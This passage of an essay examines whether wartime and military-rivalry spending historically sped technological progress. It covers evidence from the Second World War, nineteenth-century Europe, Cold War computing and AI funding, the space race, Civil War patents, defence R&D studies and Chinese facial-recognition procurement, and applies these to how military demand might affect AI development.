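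Field thinks his capital figure is, if anything, too low, because the wartime stock was newer and included more short-lived equipment. But he also argues that many government plants were badly suited to peacetime and sold for a fraction of their cost. If so, valuing them at cost exaggerates what they could contribute, and part of the measured fall reflects poor investments rather than poor methods. The direction of the change therefore looks more certain than its size. Even zero growth would be a sharp break from the growth of the 1930s.

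### How to price a bomber

Productivity can fall overall even while the cost of making each weapon falls. Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds the B-24, stops to replace its tools, and then builds the larger B-29. Costs fall during each run, but the first B-29 costs far more than the last B-24.

Suppose the cost of a B-24 falls from 100 to 60 over its production run, and the cost of a B-29 then falls from 300 to 180. If one B-29 is worth three B-24s, the last B-29 costs the equivalent of 60 per B-24, and productivity is the same as at the end of the B-24 run. If it is worth only two, the equivalent cost is 90, and productivity has fallen by a third even though both learning curves slope down.

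The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average. It flew further, carried more and had a pressurised cabin, but these improvements, unlike a computer's extra speed, had no market price that statisticians could use.

Munitions made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944, so this problem affects the figures for the whole economy. Field distrusts the government's later price index for defence goods, which shows falling prices. He notes that the economists Simon Kuznets, Solomon Fabricant and Geoffrey Moore doubted that munitions prices were flat or falling. Two government economists admitted in 1943 that they had assumed flat prices because their data were inadequate. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production is not independent evidence of productivity gains, because by 1944 more than half of it came from hours worked, which officials had marked up for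 assumed gains.

The measured productivity gain in aircraft production depends heavily on the unit of output. In Ilzetzki's figures, the number of aircraft produced grew about 40 per cent more between 1942 and 1945 than the labour and floor space used to make them. Measured by the weight of the aircraft, the gain was roughly 250 per cent. Field's use of consumer prices for munitions is also open to question, and he concedes that his wartime figures are less certain than the comparison of 1941 with 1948, when factories made few munitions.

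### Gordon and the 2025 symposium

The American economist Robert Gordon takes the opposite view. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he called the war an "economic miracle" and argued that it permanently raised productivity. In his account, firms learned to produce efficiently under pressure and used those lessons to meet the huge civilian demand after the war. "People do not forget", he wrote. Thompson's finding that shipyards lost little of what they had learned supports him, but skill at building Liberty ships was useful after the war only if someone wanted to buy them.

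Gordon estimated that TFP across the whole economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year in the 1930s and 3.4 per cent in the 1940s. Field objects to using 1940 as the dividing line because unemployment was still near 15 per cent. Productivity tends to be low in a slump, so this choice makes growth look slower in the 1930s and faster in the 1940s.

When Field measured from 1941 to 1948 instead, TFP grew by at most 2.63 per cent a year, nearly the same as the rate of about 2.8 per cent from 1929 to 1941. The gap widens to 1.80 against 3.29 per cent only after he adjusts for unemployment, which was still almost 10 per cent in 1941. The adjustment relies on his own rule that each one-point fall in the unemployment rate adds about a point to TFP. Field has a strong case that TFP grew no faster in the war years than in the Depression years, but a weaker one that it grew far more slowly.

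He also found that the wartime gains came mainly from shops, railways and utilities. The war had forced these sectors to manage with less capital, and they were still doing the same kind of work in 1948.

A symposium in the journal *Social Science History* discussed Field's book in 2025. Gordon did not contribute, and most of those who did accepted the book's main argument, so the symposium did not fully test it. *Economics of the Second World War*, the symposium's introduction, suggests that the American experience was probably not an anomaly, and Vincent Geloso gave supporting evidence from Canada. Peter Meyer raised the common argument that wartime factories hired many inexperienced workers. If that lowered the quality of labour, Field's figures would overstate the fall in TFP. Field replied that employers valued women's dexterity in electronics and small assembly work, and that the change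 in products had made much of the older workers' experience less useful.

Hugh Rockoff suggested in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (2025) that success in the war gave engineers confidence and made managers more willing to fund them, a benefit that productivity figures might miss. His example was his father, a rubber chemist, who filed 0.5 successful patents a year during the war and 1.8 a year afterwards. Rockoff could not trace the later patents to anything his father had learned in the war, and thought they were probably due mainly to the growth of his father's company. Field answered that the same confidence may have helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

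Field's counterfactual needs more scrutiny than it received in the symposium. He assumes that without the war, manufacturing TFP would have kept growing as fast as it did in the 1930s. But growth was already slowing before the war, by his own figures, from 5.12 per cent a year in the 1920s. From 1949 to 1973 it was only 1.49 per cent a year. The war may have contributed to that slowdown, but the earlier trend could explain some of it.

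### Which lessons lasted

Both sides can accept that factories learned a great deal about making particular weapons, and that a lesson has lasting economic value only if someone keeps using it. Field says his conclusion about the post-war economy would hold even if wartime productivity had risen, because the country soon stopped making most of the products.

The history of aircraft supports him. Most of the 21 American models with wartime production runs above 5,000 had gone out of production by the end of 1945. The B-52, a leading American bomber of the following decades, had a total run of 742. Manufacturers scrapped most of their single-purpose machine tools. Transport equipment other than cars, including ships and aircraft, rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 per cent in 1948.

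More general lessons were more likely to last. Field allows for moderate gains in knowledge of how to mass-produce aircraft, and Ilzetzki cites histories in which firms kept improving their wartime methods for decades. But much of that knowledge had come from civilian industry, since car makers had used assembly lines long before the war.

### Military chips and models

The same reasoning applies to AI. Chip makers learn by doing, but much of what they learn is how to reduce defects in a particular process. The closest evidence on whether this learning carries over to a new process comes from DRAM, the ordinary memory chips used in computers. According to Lafond and colleagues, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1994 that experience with one generation helped with another in only two of the seven generations they studied. They also found that firms learned a good deal from one another,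 even across borders.

A military order therefore helps civilian AI most when it is for the same chips, or at least for chips made by the same process. A special missile chip made on an older production line would do little for data centres. The size of the order matters too. Wartime orders multiplied the number of aircraft ever built by six. If military orders raised the total output of an established AI chip by 10 per cent, a 20 per cent learning curve would lower its cost by only about 3 per cent. If the factory were already full and military chips replaced civilian ones, total output would not rise.

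Advanced chip factories probably have fewer easy gains left than the aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied, because they already run day and night with highly standardised methods. Even at the peak in 1942, the typical aircraft plant used only about half the hours it could have worked, and many plants were still moving away from handwork. So Ilzetzki's results may not apply to chip factories, even though these often run close to capacity.

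AI models differ from mass-produced goods because a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so the learning happens while people train and run the model. A team that trains a model to recognise tanks in radar images will learn a lot about radar images, but that will be little help to a company that wants a model to write software. But better ways to keep thousands of chips working together, or to answer each question with less compute, would carry over to almost any large model.

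A military programme that develops general models could speed up frontier AI if civilian developers can use its methods. A programme that adapts a commercial model for the battlefield would mostly benefit from what the company had already learned, much as aircraft plants did from the car industry.

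## Military rivalry without war

Wartime research and mass production came with enormous losses. If governments invest in technology because they fear war, as Cowen suggests, a country might get much of the same progress without fighting. Europe between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War is a useful test because its main powers kept arming but fought one another much less than before. The Cold War is a more recent test and closer to AI, since American military money paid for much of the early research in computing and AI.

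### The tournament model

Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land by 1800, before industrialisation had reached most of Europe. The economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes this to constant war among European rulers (*Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, 2012; *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, 2015). He argues that their contest rewarded military spending, and that each war taught them how to improve firearms, artillery, warships and fortifications.

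His model has two rulers who compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each first decides whether to pay a fixed cost b, which covers things like setting up an army and a tax system. A ruler who pays it then chooses how many units of military resources to buy, z₁ for the first ruler and z₂ for the second. A unit costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂. These costs include the political trouble of raising taxes, so they are higher for a king whose nobles resist him. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total resources, so the first ruler expects to gain:

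P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

He keeps buying until one more unit adds only as much to his expected winnings as it costs. Differentiating with respect to z₁ gives P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁. The same step for his rival gives P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives P/(z₁ + z₂) = c₁ + c₂, so the total, which Hoffman treats as total military spending, is:

Z = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit costs each ruler 1. The two rulers buy 25 units each, and each has an even chance of winning. Each therefore expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25 before subtracting the fixed cost.

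Now suppose the second ruler's unit cost is 3. Total purchases fall to 25 units, with the first ruler buying 18.75 and the second 6.25. The first wins three times out of four and expects to gain 75 − 18.75 = 56.25. The second expects only 25 − 18.75 = 6.25. If the fixed cost is 10, the second ruler would lose by taking part, so he stays out, and the first has no reason to arm. In the model, spending is therefore heaviest when the prize is large, resources are cheap and the rivals are evenly matched.

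To connect spending with better weapons, Hoffman treats each unit of spending as a chance to find an improvement. The next pair of rulers starts with the best one. If the possible improvements range evenly from zero to a limit a, which depends on existing knowledge, the best of Z attempts will on average be:

x = a × Z/(Z + 1)

Four attempts get 80 per cent of the way to the limit on average, and eight get about 89 per cent. Doubling the spending from four attempts to eight therefore improves the result by only a ninth, while doubling *a* would double it. The exact numbers depend on assuming that improvements are evenly distributed, but the model shows why military spending alone eventually yields few new discoveries.

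Progress can also slow because one side wins. In Japan, gunpowder weapons improved quickly during the civil wars of the sixteenth century, but much less after the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country and had no serious rival. China did have enemies, but they were often nomads, against whom early gunpowder weapons were of little use, so it had less reason to spend on them.

### Better weapons in an armed peace

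In the original model, rulers at peace spend nothing on arms, which doesn't fit the nineteenth century. Western Europe had 115 years of war per century between 1650 and 1815, with overlapping wars counted separately, but only 26 between 1816 and 1913. Military deaths fell from about 41,000 a year to 9,000. Yet even after Hoffman filtered out temporary wartime increases, the great powers' real military spending grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1816 to 1913, a more than fivefold rise over the period.

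He explains this by changing what the rulers compete for. They could not share glory or a victory over religious enemies, but they could divide territory by negotiation, and they needed armies to back up their demands. Spending in this armed peace is d × P/C, where P is the prize, C is the two rulers' combined unit cost (c₁ + c₂), and d is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the prize to allow for the damage a war would do. With a prize of 100, a combined cost of 2 and d at 0.8, spending falls from 50 in war to 40 in armed peace. But conscription and tax reform made armies cheaper to raise. If they cut the combined cost to 1.25, spending rises to 64, more than in the original wars.

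Navies and armies could use this money to test weapons without a battle. In 1845, the British navy staged a tug-of-war between a paddle steamer and a ship with a screw propeller. The propeller won, though the last sceptics gave in only after the Crimean War. Private inventors responded to military orders. In 1857, the navy received six proposals for protecting ships with armour. After it decided in 1858 to build armoured ships, it received more than 590 over the next four and a half years. Hoffman uses an index of theoretical killing power to compare weapons. By the First World War, infantry rifles were more than ten times as deadly on this index as eighteenth-century muskets, and artillery was more than a thousand times as destructive as Napoleon's best field guns.

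These gains are impressive, even if field guns proved of little use against troops in trenches. But they came during the Industrial Revolution, and Hoffman himself considers its new science and engineering critical to them. Only a small part of the military budget went on new technology. In France, new ships, arms and equipment took about 6 per cent of defence spending between 1820 and 1864. There is good evidence that rivalry turned new engineering into better weapons, but much weaker evidence that it produced the engineering.

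A comparison across countries also suggests that military spending mainly changed the direction of invention. *Military Spending and Innovation* (Danzer, Danzer and Feuerbaum, 2023) examines more than 14,000 exhibits from 16 European countries at the world fairs of 1851 and 1876. Countries that spent more on their armed forces were not more innovative overall, but a larger share of their exhibits was in food processing. An extra percentage point of GDP in military spending was associated with a 2.2-point rise in that share, which averaged about 7 per cent. The link with weapons was weaker, perhaps because armies often bought guns abroad but food at home. This is only a correlation, as Danzer and colleagues say, and exhibits are a rough measure of invention.

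### Ruttan on military procurement

The American economist Vernon Ruttan made a much stronger claim for military demand in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). He studied six general-purpose technologies (ones that many industries use and that keep improving): interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. He argued that in each case the American armed forces or related agencies paid for research that companies would not fund, or bought early versions that were too expensive for civilians.

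This is plausible for a technology that takes decades to mature. Its benefits spread across so many industries that a company paying for the early work can expect to capture only a small part of them. A military buyer can justify the cost if it needs the product for just one important job.

Ruttan judged that all six technologies would have developed more slowly without military demand, and some much more slowly or not at all. Nuclear power was his clearest case. These are historical judgements about each industry, not based on a statistical model. He started from technologies that had succeeded, which leaves out failures such as the nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the United States spent 15 years and about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. We also can't tell from the histories what the engineers would otherwise have worked on, which is the same problem Quiggin's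 readers had with wartime research.

Ruttan doubted that the pattern would continue. He thought changes in the American economy and defence industry might prevent military purchases from playing that role again, and he did not expect private companies to replace them as a source of new general-purpose technologies. He therefore asked, without enthusiasm, whether the next such technology would require a major war or the threat of one. He expected mostly incremental progress over the following half century.

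### Air defence, microchips and ARPA

Computing is the best case for examining his argument, because the military paid for different things at different stages. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the American air force wanted to combine reports from many radar stations quickly enough to direct fighters against incoming bombers. Most computers then worked through a batch of calculations and printed the answer, but MIT was building Whirlwind, which could respond to events as they happened. It had begun as a flight simulator for the navy.

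Whirlwind became the basis of SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence network with more than 20 computer centres across North America. IBM built the computers, which contained tens of thousands of vacuum tubes, and the first centre began work in 1958. Estimates of the total cost start at about $8 billion, roughly four times the cost of the atomic bomb before adjusting for inflation.

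SAGE was more useful to the computer industry than to air defence. By the time the network was complete, the Soviet Union had long-range missiles that SAGE could not stop. But the work on Whirlwind and SAGE produced a reliable form of memory that most computers used until the 1970s, and it trained thousands of programmers. IBM used what it had learned to build an airline reservation system for American Airlines in the early 1960s. Businesses would have bought computers without this work, since J. Lyons, a British catering company, was already running its own in 1951. SAGE probably did most for computers that respond immediately, which few businesses would have paid to develop in the 1950s.

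The military contributed to integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, mainly by buying them. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild developed them in 1958 and 1959, largely without military research money. According to the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the American government bought all of the country's output in 1962, when a circuit cost about $50 on average. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share to 37 per cent. The early orders were largely for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, whose designers would pay heavily to save weight. Because integrated circuits were so new, these orders could lower costs much more than the same orders would have ten years later.

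The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the American government created in 1958 after Sputnik, funded research that was much further from practical use. In 1962 it hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers directly instead of handing over a stack of punched cards. He paid for systems that let many people share one machine. His successors funded computer graphics and the ARPANET, which linked its first four sites in 1969 and later grew into the internet.

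The wartime research agency OSRD would probably have rejected most of these projects, because they could not have helped win the war. ARPA had no war to win when it started, so it could wait for results. Rivalry has this advantage over fighting, at least for technologies whose uses are not yet clear.

### How military money shaped AI research

AI began as a field outside the armed forces. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, but military money soon became important. In the late 1950s the Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units). In 1963 ARPA gave MIT about $2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. ARPA also became the main funder of AI at Stanford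 and Carnegie Mellon. ARPA's Licklider chose researchers he trusted and mostly let them decide what to work on.

This freedom did not last. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct relationship to a military function. ARPA increasingly wanted projects with a clear use. In 1971 it began a five-year programme to make computers understand speech. By 1976 a Carnegie Mellon system could handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, roughly the programme's target, but ARPA did not fund a successor. Money for AI also became scarce for reasons other than politics. Britain cut its civilian funding after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field's results in 1973.

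Military money returned in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. ARPA, by then called DARPA, justified the programme by citing the Soviet military threat and a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers, so the rivalry was partly commercial. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, reports that DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years without achieving the machine intelligence it had hoped for. The agency cut AI funding in the late 1980s and moved towards faster computers.

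The programme did have some military benefits. The armed forces used DARPA-funded planning software to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and a DARPA director later claimed that the software had repaid 30 years of investment in AI. This claim is hard to check, and it came from the agency that had made the investment.

ARPA funded AI research patiently in the 1960s, grew impatient in the 1970s, and was generous again for a few years in the 1980s. None of these changes followed closely from scientific progress. Military money almost certainly expanded AI research in its first decades, since few universities could have bought the computers themselves. Whether it made today's AI arrive much sooner is far less clear, because most of ARPA's early AI grants went to programs that followed rules written by people, while current systems are neural networks that learn from data.

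### What the space race did for the economy

The race to the Moon is a better-measured example, although a civilian agency, NASA, ran the American effort. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966 (in 2021 dollars), and its contractors' workforce grew from about 30,000 in 1960 to 377,000 in 1965.

Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, studied how this spending affected American manufacturing. NASA chose capable companies, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the spending with growth that would have happened anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space programme needed. They then used American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies, and followed these industries from 1947 to 1992. Before the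 space race, industries with more of the relevant patents had grown at much the same rate as others.

Kantor and Whalley found that US counties that had specialised in space technology before the space race gained more NASA work, employment, capital and output than others after it began. Each extra dollar of contracts was associated with about $1.60 of extra manufacturing value added, both during the space race and afterwards. Other studies have found similar effects for ordinary government spending, so space research seems to have raised output about as much per dollar as other spending. Kantor and Whalley found no sign that new technology had made neighbouring firms more productive.

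Their method would miss some benefits, including those from research at universities and NASA's own centres, and gains abroad or outside manufacturing, where satellites and software may have mattered most. Even so, Kantor and Whalley became less positive about the results. They called the economic effects "meaningful" in the 2023 draft but "only modest" in the abstract of the published article (Kantor and Whalley, 2025). In a summary from Florida State University (2026), Kantor said that the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were much more targeted than people often assume.

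This is less encouraging than Gross and Sampat's finding that wartime research contracts led to decades of extra patenting. Both results can be true, because patents can multiply in a field without visibly raising the productivity of local factories. NASA also hired from a busy economy. Inventors in space industries moved towards places with the relevant skills and may have left useful work behind.

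A long rivalry is also expensive. Eloranta and Hoffman estimate that American military spending averaged 6.7 per cent of GDP from the end of the Second World War to 1991. Over 46 years, this adds up to about three years of national output. Britain spent more than half its output on the military during the Second World War, which adds up to at least two and a half years of output over five years. The Cold War did not destroy American cities, but it carried a risk of nuclear war that these figures leave out.

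Most Cold War spending went on forces and weapons, though, and only a small part on the research that later helped civilians. NASA received little more than 0.7 per cent of GDP at its peak. A government could have paid for that research without the rest of the rivalry, but the rapid fall in NASA's budget after the Moon landing suggests that many voters would not have agreed to it without a Soviet threat.

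### From civilian industry to the armed forces

Ruttan follows technologies from the armed forces into civilian life, while Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, follow them in the opposite direction. They accept that military investment helped to start some general-purpose technologies, but say it isn't necessary, since commercial work started others, including steam power. They argue that after the early stages, the armed forces usually depend on civilian industry to develop the technology further.

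Electricity is their main example. Engineers developed practical generators in the 1870s and 1880s, but military uses kept spreading for decades, through radio, searchlights, submarines and systems for aiming guns. A factory gained little from replacing its steam engine with one electric motor, and much more once it gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work. Armed forces have to make similar changes across many units, with equipment and skills that come largely from civilian firms.

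In 1904, Russia's armed forces became the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But the country had too little electrical industry to make full use of the technology. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. They therefore expect AI to change armies slowly, and to favour countries with a strong civilian AI industry over those that hope to leap ahead with a few new weapons.

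Ding and Dafoe's argument mostly concerns how a technology spreads, while Ruttan's concerns how it begins, so the two are compatible. They disagree more about whether the military is needed at the start. (They also disagree about aircraft, which Ruttan counts as a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe do not, because aircraft engines have too few uses.) Computing supports both sides. Military buyers hastened the arrival of real-time computers and cheap microchips, but most of the later growth came from civilian demand.

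### Rivalry when private firms lead

AI has passed the stage at which Ruttan's mechanism is strongest. Many of the chips that train AI models developed from graphics processors for video games, and Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. Private companies now spend so much on AI (see the section on government mobilisation) that military orders can't have the effect they had on integrated circuits in 1962, when the government was the only important buyer. Ruttan was too pessimistic about private companies on this point, although public grants kept neural network research going through long periods when it had few commercial uses.

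A military rival could still make AI spending grow. In Hoffman's model, spending rises in proportion to the prize, so a government that thinks advanced AI will decide the balance of power should be willing to pay more than AI's commercial value. But the extra money would buy less progress if companies had already tried the most promising ideas, or if there were no more chips to buy. The model also implies that raising a rival's costs can reduce total spending. In the earlier example, tripling one ruler's costs halved the two sides' combined spending. If the military contest ended, companies with civilian customers would still have reason to invest, unlike the rulers in the model. The model also leaves out how carefully rivals build AI. That question needs a different model, and the section on caution discusses it.

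Military funding would probably make the most difference where private investors see little profit. It could pay for new kinds of chips that are many years from sale, or for methods to protect models from theft and sabotage. The history of ARPA suggests that such work needs a patient funder, and a government in an intense race may be less patient than the US government was in 1962.

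## What wartime demand promotes and what it displaces

Armed forces affect invention by buying goods as well as by funding research. When a war starts, they can become the largest buyers of many goods within months, and inventors who never receive a research grant respond to those orders.

An inventor deciding whether a project is worth the trouble can compare its cost with the profit it might bring:

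expected profit = p × Q × (P − c) − F

The expected profit from an invention is the chance that it works, times the number sold, times the profit on each sale (the price minus the production cost), minus the cost of development. Suppose a new cartridge costs $10,000 to develop, has a 50% chance of working and would earn $1 a box. With peacetime sales of 5,000 boxes, the expected loss is $7,500. If an army wants 100,000 boxes, the expected profit is $40,000. Meanwhile, an improved piano may stop being worth developing because piano makers can't get wire or workers. The army also influences the price and decides which features matter, so it affects the design of inventions as well as their number.

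### Patents in the American Civil War

American patenting grew by about 19 per cent a year before the Civil War. The economic historian Khan (2015) reports in *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation* that grants then fell from 4,363 in 1860 to 3,040 in 1861, and had recovered only to 3,781 by 1863. Between 1860 and 1863, patents for cannon, projectiles, small arms, cartridges and tents rose from 128 to 403, which means that all other patents fell by about a fifth.

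To find out who made the military inventions, Khan traced 1,359 inventors through the censuses of 1860 and 1870, which recorded occupations and wealth. About three-quarters of the people who patented miscellaneous war goods, such as knapsacks and ambulances, had never held a patent before. The share was 58 per cent among weapons inventors and about 40 per cent among inventors of civilian goods. The war attracted new people to invention, but many soon stopped. The inventors with the most military patents were usually manufacturers and professionals who had already specialised in weapons.

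Few military inventors got rich. Daniel Wesson, of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, increased his wealth from $1,000 to $350,000 over the decade, but he was an extreme case. Experienced inventors who switched to military work during the war did significantly worse than comparable inventors who did not. Khan suggests that so many people switched that they drove down the return on each invention. She concludes that the war temporarily misallocated inventive talent. This is reasonable, but an inventor's wealth in the census is a poor guide to the invention's value to the country, because it would not reflect the benefit of a better rifle that shortened the war.

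Patenting recovered quickly, with more than 12,300 grants in 1867. Khan therefore rejects Nef's fear that war destroys the capacity for later progress, and suggests that the conflict may simply have delayed some inventions. The size of the wartime loss depends heavily on how many patents would have been granted without the war. Americans received 20,779 patents from 1861 to 1865, only about 1,000 fewer than if grants had stayed at their 1860 level. If grants had kept growing by 19 per cent a year, the shortfall would be about 17,000. Growth that fast rarely lasts, so the true loss probably lies between these two estimates.

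### Artificial limbs in two wars

About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the Civil War with an amputated limb, and the First World War left about 300,000 amputee veterans worldwide. In *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, Clemens and Rogers (2023) found that for several years in each war, American patents for artificial limbs ran at almost 2.7 times their usual level relative to patents in other medical and mechanical fields. Spain fought in neither war, and its limb patents did not rise. In the Civil War, a 10 per cent increase in potential revenue brought roughly 10 per cent more patents, a stronger response than economists usually find for medical products over longer periods.

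The designs changed too. Clemens and Rogers read 1,200 patents closely and used machine learning to extend their classification to many more. They found that features meant to make production cheaper or easier became twice as common in patents for artificial limbs during the Civil War, but the rise was much smaller in the First World War.

The Union's payment rules help to explain this. For much of the war, the government paid $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and makers could not charge the soldier extra. One leading manufacturer told the government that a leg cost him $150 to make. At that cost he would lose $75 on each one, so attracting more orders with a better leg would only increase his losses unless he halved the cost. The shift towards cheaper production was larger for arms, which had lower profit margins than legs.

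Soldiers in the Civil War could choose who supplied their artificial limbs, and inventors paid more attention to comfort. By the First World War, military doctors had much more control over the choice, and they wanted veterans back at work. Patents then put less emphasis on comfort and more on attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking.

The two wars were fought half a century apart and differed in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that purchasing rules caused all these changes. The difference between artificial arms and legs within the same war is better evidence. Patent texts show what inventors were trying to improve, which may differ from what helped the people who wore the limbs.

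### The halt to American television

During the Second World War, the American government used direct orders as well as prices to redirect industry. Commercial television had begun on 1 July 1941, and Americans owned only a few thousand sets when the War Production Board stopped their production in the spring of 1942. A handful of stations kept broadcasting for a few hours a week, while many television engineers moved to radar and other military electronics. Factories could make civilian sets again from late 1945, and by 1950 they made about 7 million a year.

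The industry lost about three and a half years of production to the halt, but military work improved some of the equipment. RCA, the leading American television company, developed a camera tube called the image orthicon during the war, partly for bombs that an operator could steer by television. It was roughly a hundred times more sensitive than earlier tubes, so stations no longer needed such harsh studio lighting. Radar also gave manufacturers experience in making cathode-ray tubes, which television sets used as screens.

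Television therefore probably reached most American homes later than it would have in peacetime, but with better cameras than in 1941. The delay for viewers may have been shorter than the halt in production, since early sets were expensive and there was little to watch.

### Private research after defence spending

Governments rarely forbid civilian products in peacetime, but defence research can still displace other work by hiring engineers who would otherwise do it. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money leads companies to spend more of their own money on research and development (R&D). For example, a company may be able to reuse a laboratory it built for a military contract, or turn what it learned there into a civilian product.

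It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because governments may support industries that are already growing or ones that are in trouble. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) addresses this problem using data on 26 industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD over 23 years. It predicts each industry's defence research spending from the national total and the industry's fixed share of that total. If aerospace always receives 40 per cent and the national total rises from $10 billion to $13 billion, the prediction for aerospace rises from $4 billion to $5.2 billion. National totals usually change because of wars, elections or terrorist attacks, which have little to do with how well aerospace companies have been doing.

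They then used these predictions to estimate α in:

ln(private R&D) = α × ln(government-funded R&D in the previous year) + controls

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen estimate that 10 per cent more government-funded research leads companies in the same industry to spend about 5 per cent more of their own money on research (their preferred elasticity is 0.518). For American aerospace in 2002, the estimate implies that about $3.0 billion of defence research brought in about $1.9 billion of private research. They also found that public funding increased private research among French companies, and that it led to some extra private research in the same industries abroad. The journal version of their paper (2025) gives a range of 5 to 6 per cent for the increase in companies' own spending.

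They estimate that American companies spend $85 billion more on research than they would if the government funded no defence research. This is a rough extrapolation, since the United States never came close to ending defence research in the years they studied. They also could not control for everything specific to a given country and year, because that would have left too little variation in their predictions. Companies might, for instance, have spent more on research because they expected large weapons orders. But military wages and ordinary weapons purchases did not predict private research, which makes this explanation less likely.

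American defence research rose by a third after the attacks of September 2001, but Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added only 0.005 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. They warn that they did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research.

### Productivity after defence and civilian research

Fieldhouse and Mertens made that comparison for the United States in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They identified 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019, and used budget papers, speeches and newspapers to work out why Congress had made each one. They excluded 46 that were responses to recessions, inflation or other short-term economic problems, and tracked the economy for up to 15 years after each of the others.

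Fieldhouse and Mertens express their results in terms of "R&D capital", the accumulated value of past research after depreciation. When a budget change for civilian agencies raised the government's R&D capital by 1 per cent, business TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent. The gain became clear after 8 to 15 years. Patents, new doctorates in science and engineering, and the number of researchers rose earlier. They estimate the rate of return on this research at 140 to 210 per cent, compared with 150 to 300 per cent in an earlier version of the paper.

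By contrast, in their main estimates, TFP was higher only from about the second to the eighth year after an increase in defence research. For each extra dollar of defence R&D capital, private R&D capital was up to 85 cents higher after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been.

| | Moretti and colleagues | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
| --- | --- | --- |
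| Data | OECD industries and French companies | The whole American economy, 1948–2021 |
| Source of variation | National defence research, divided among industries by fixed shares | Changes in agency budgets made for reasons other than the business cycle |
| Time allowed for an effect | Mainly the following year | Up to 15 years |
| Effect of defence research on private research | 5 to 6 per cent more for each 10 per cent of public money | An early rise, then a fall |
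| Effect on productivity | A small gain | No lasting gain |

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Moretti and his co-authors mostly measured companies' research spending a year later, and Fieldhouse and Mertens also found an early increase in private research. A company can spend more on research without making the rest of the economy more productive, especially if the research is meant to improve a missile. The productivity gain Moretti and his co-authors estimated is also so small that it would barely show in national figures.

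Defence and civilian funding also paid for different kinds of research. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, while civilian increases put more into basic research and sustained that funding for longer. Military secrecy may also have slowed the spread of results. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that the benefits of defence research may take more than 15 years to appear, as GPS did for many civilian users. Their estimates for defence are very imprecise, and they cite another study, by Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico, which found that military spending raised long-run productivity by increasing the share of public money going to research.

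When Fieldhouse and Mertens looked only at NASA's budget changes, they found that national TFP rose by about as much as it did for civilian research as a whole. Kantor and Whalley found modest local effects, but a local study of manufacturing would miss the wider benefits that national figures include.

More money for defence research did not take money from civilian agencies in these data, and civilian R&D capital rose after defence budgets did. But the data begin after the Second World War, and in a larger war a government might have to choose between the two kinds of research. In a follow-up paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) found that recent American budget cuts fell mainly on defence research, and warned that cuts to civilian research could do more harm. On their estimates, a government that paid for weapons research by cutting civilian research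 would probably lower productivity in the long run.

### Facial recognition in China

Government orders can give an AI company data as well as money. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined this in *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China. They matched more than 9,000 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases, and found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, they used changes in the weather, which affect whether people protest.

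The suppliers then developed more software for private customers as well as for the government, and became more likely to export. According to MIT's summary of the study, a company produced about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after it won a contract than in the two years before. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts lost out.

In a related study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts from police forces with many surveillance cameras to contracts from forces with few. Companies with access to more video went on to develop more commercial software. This suggests that the data helped the companies, as well as the government's money.

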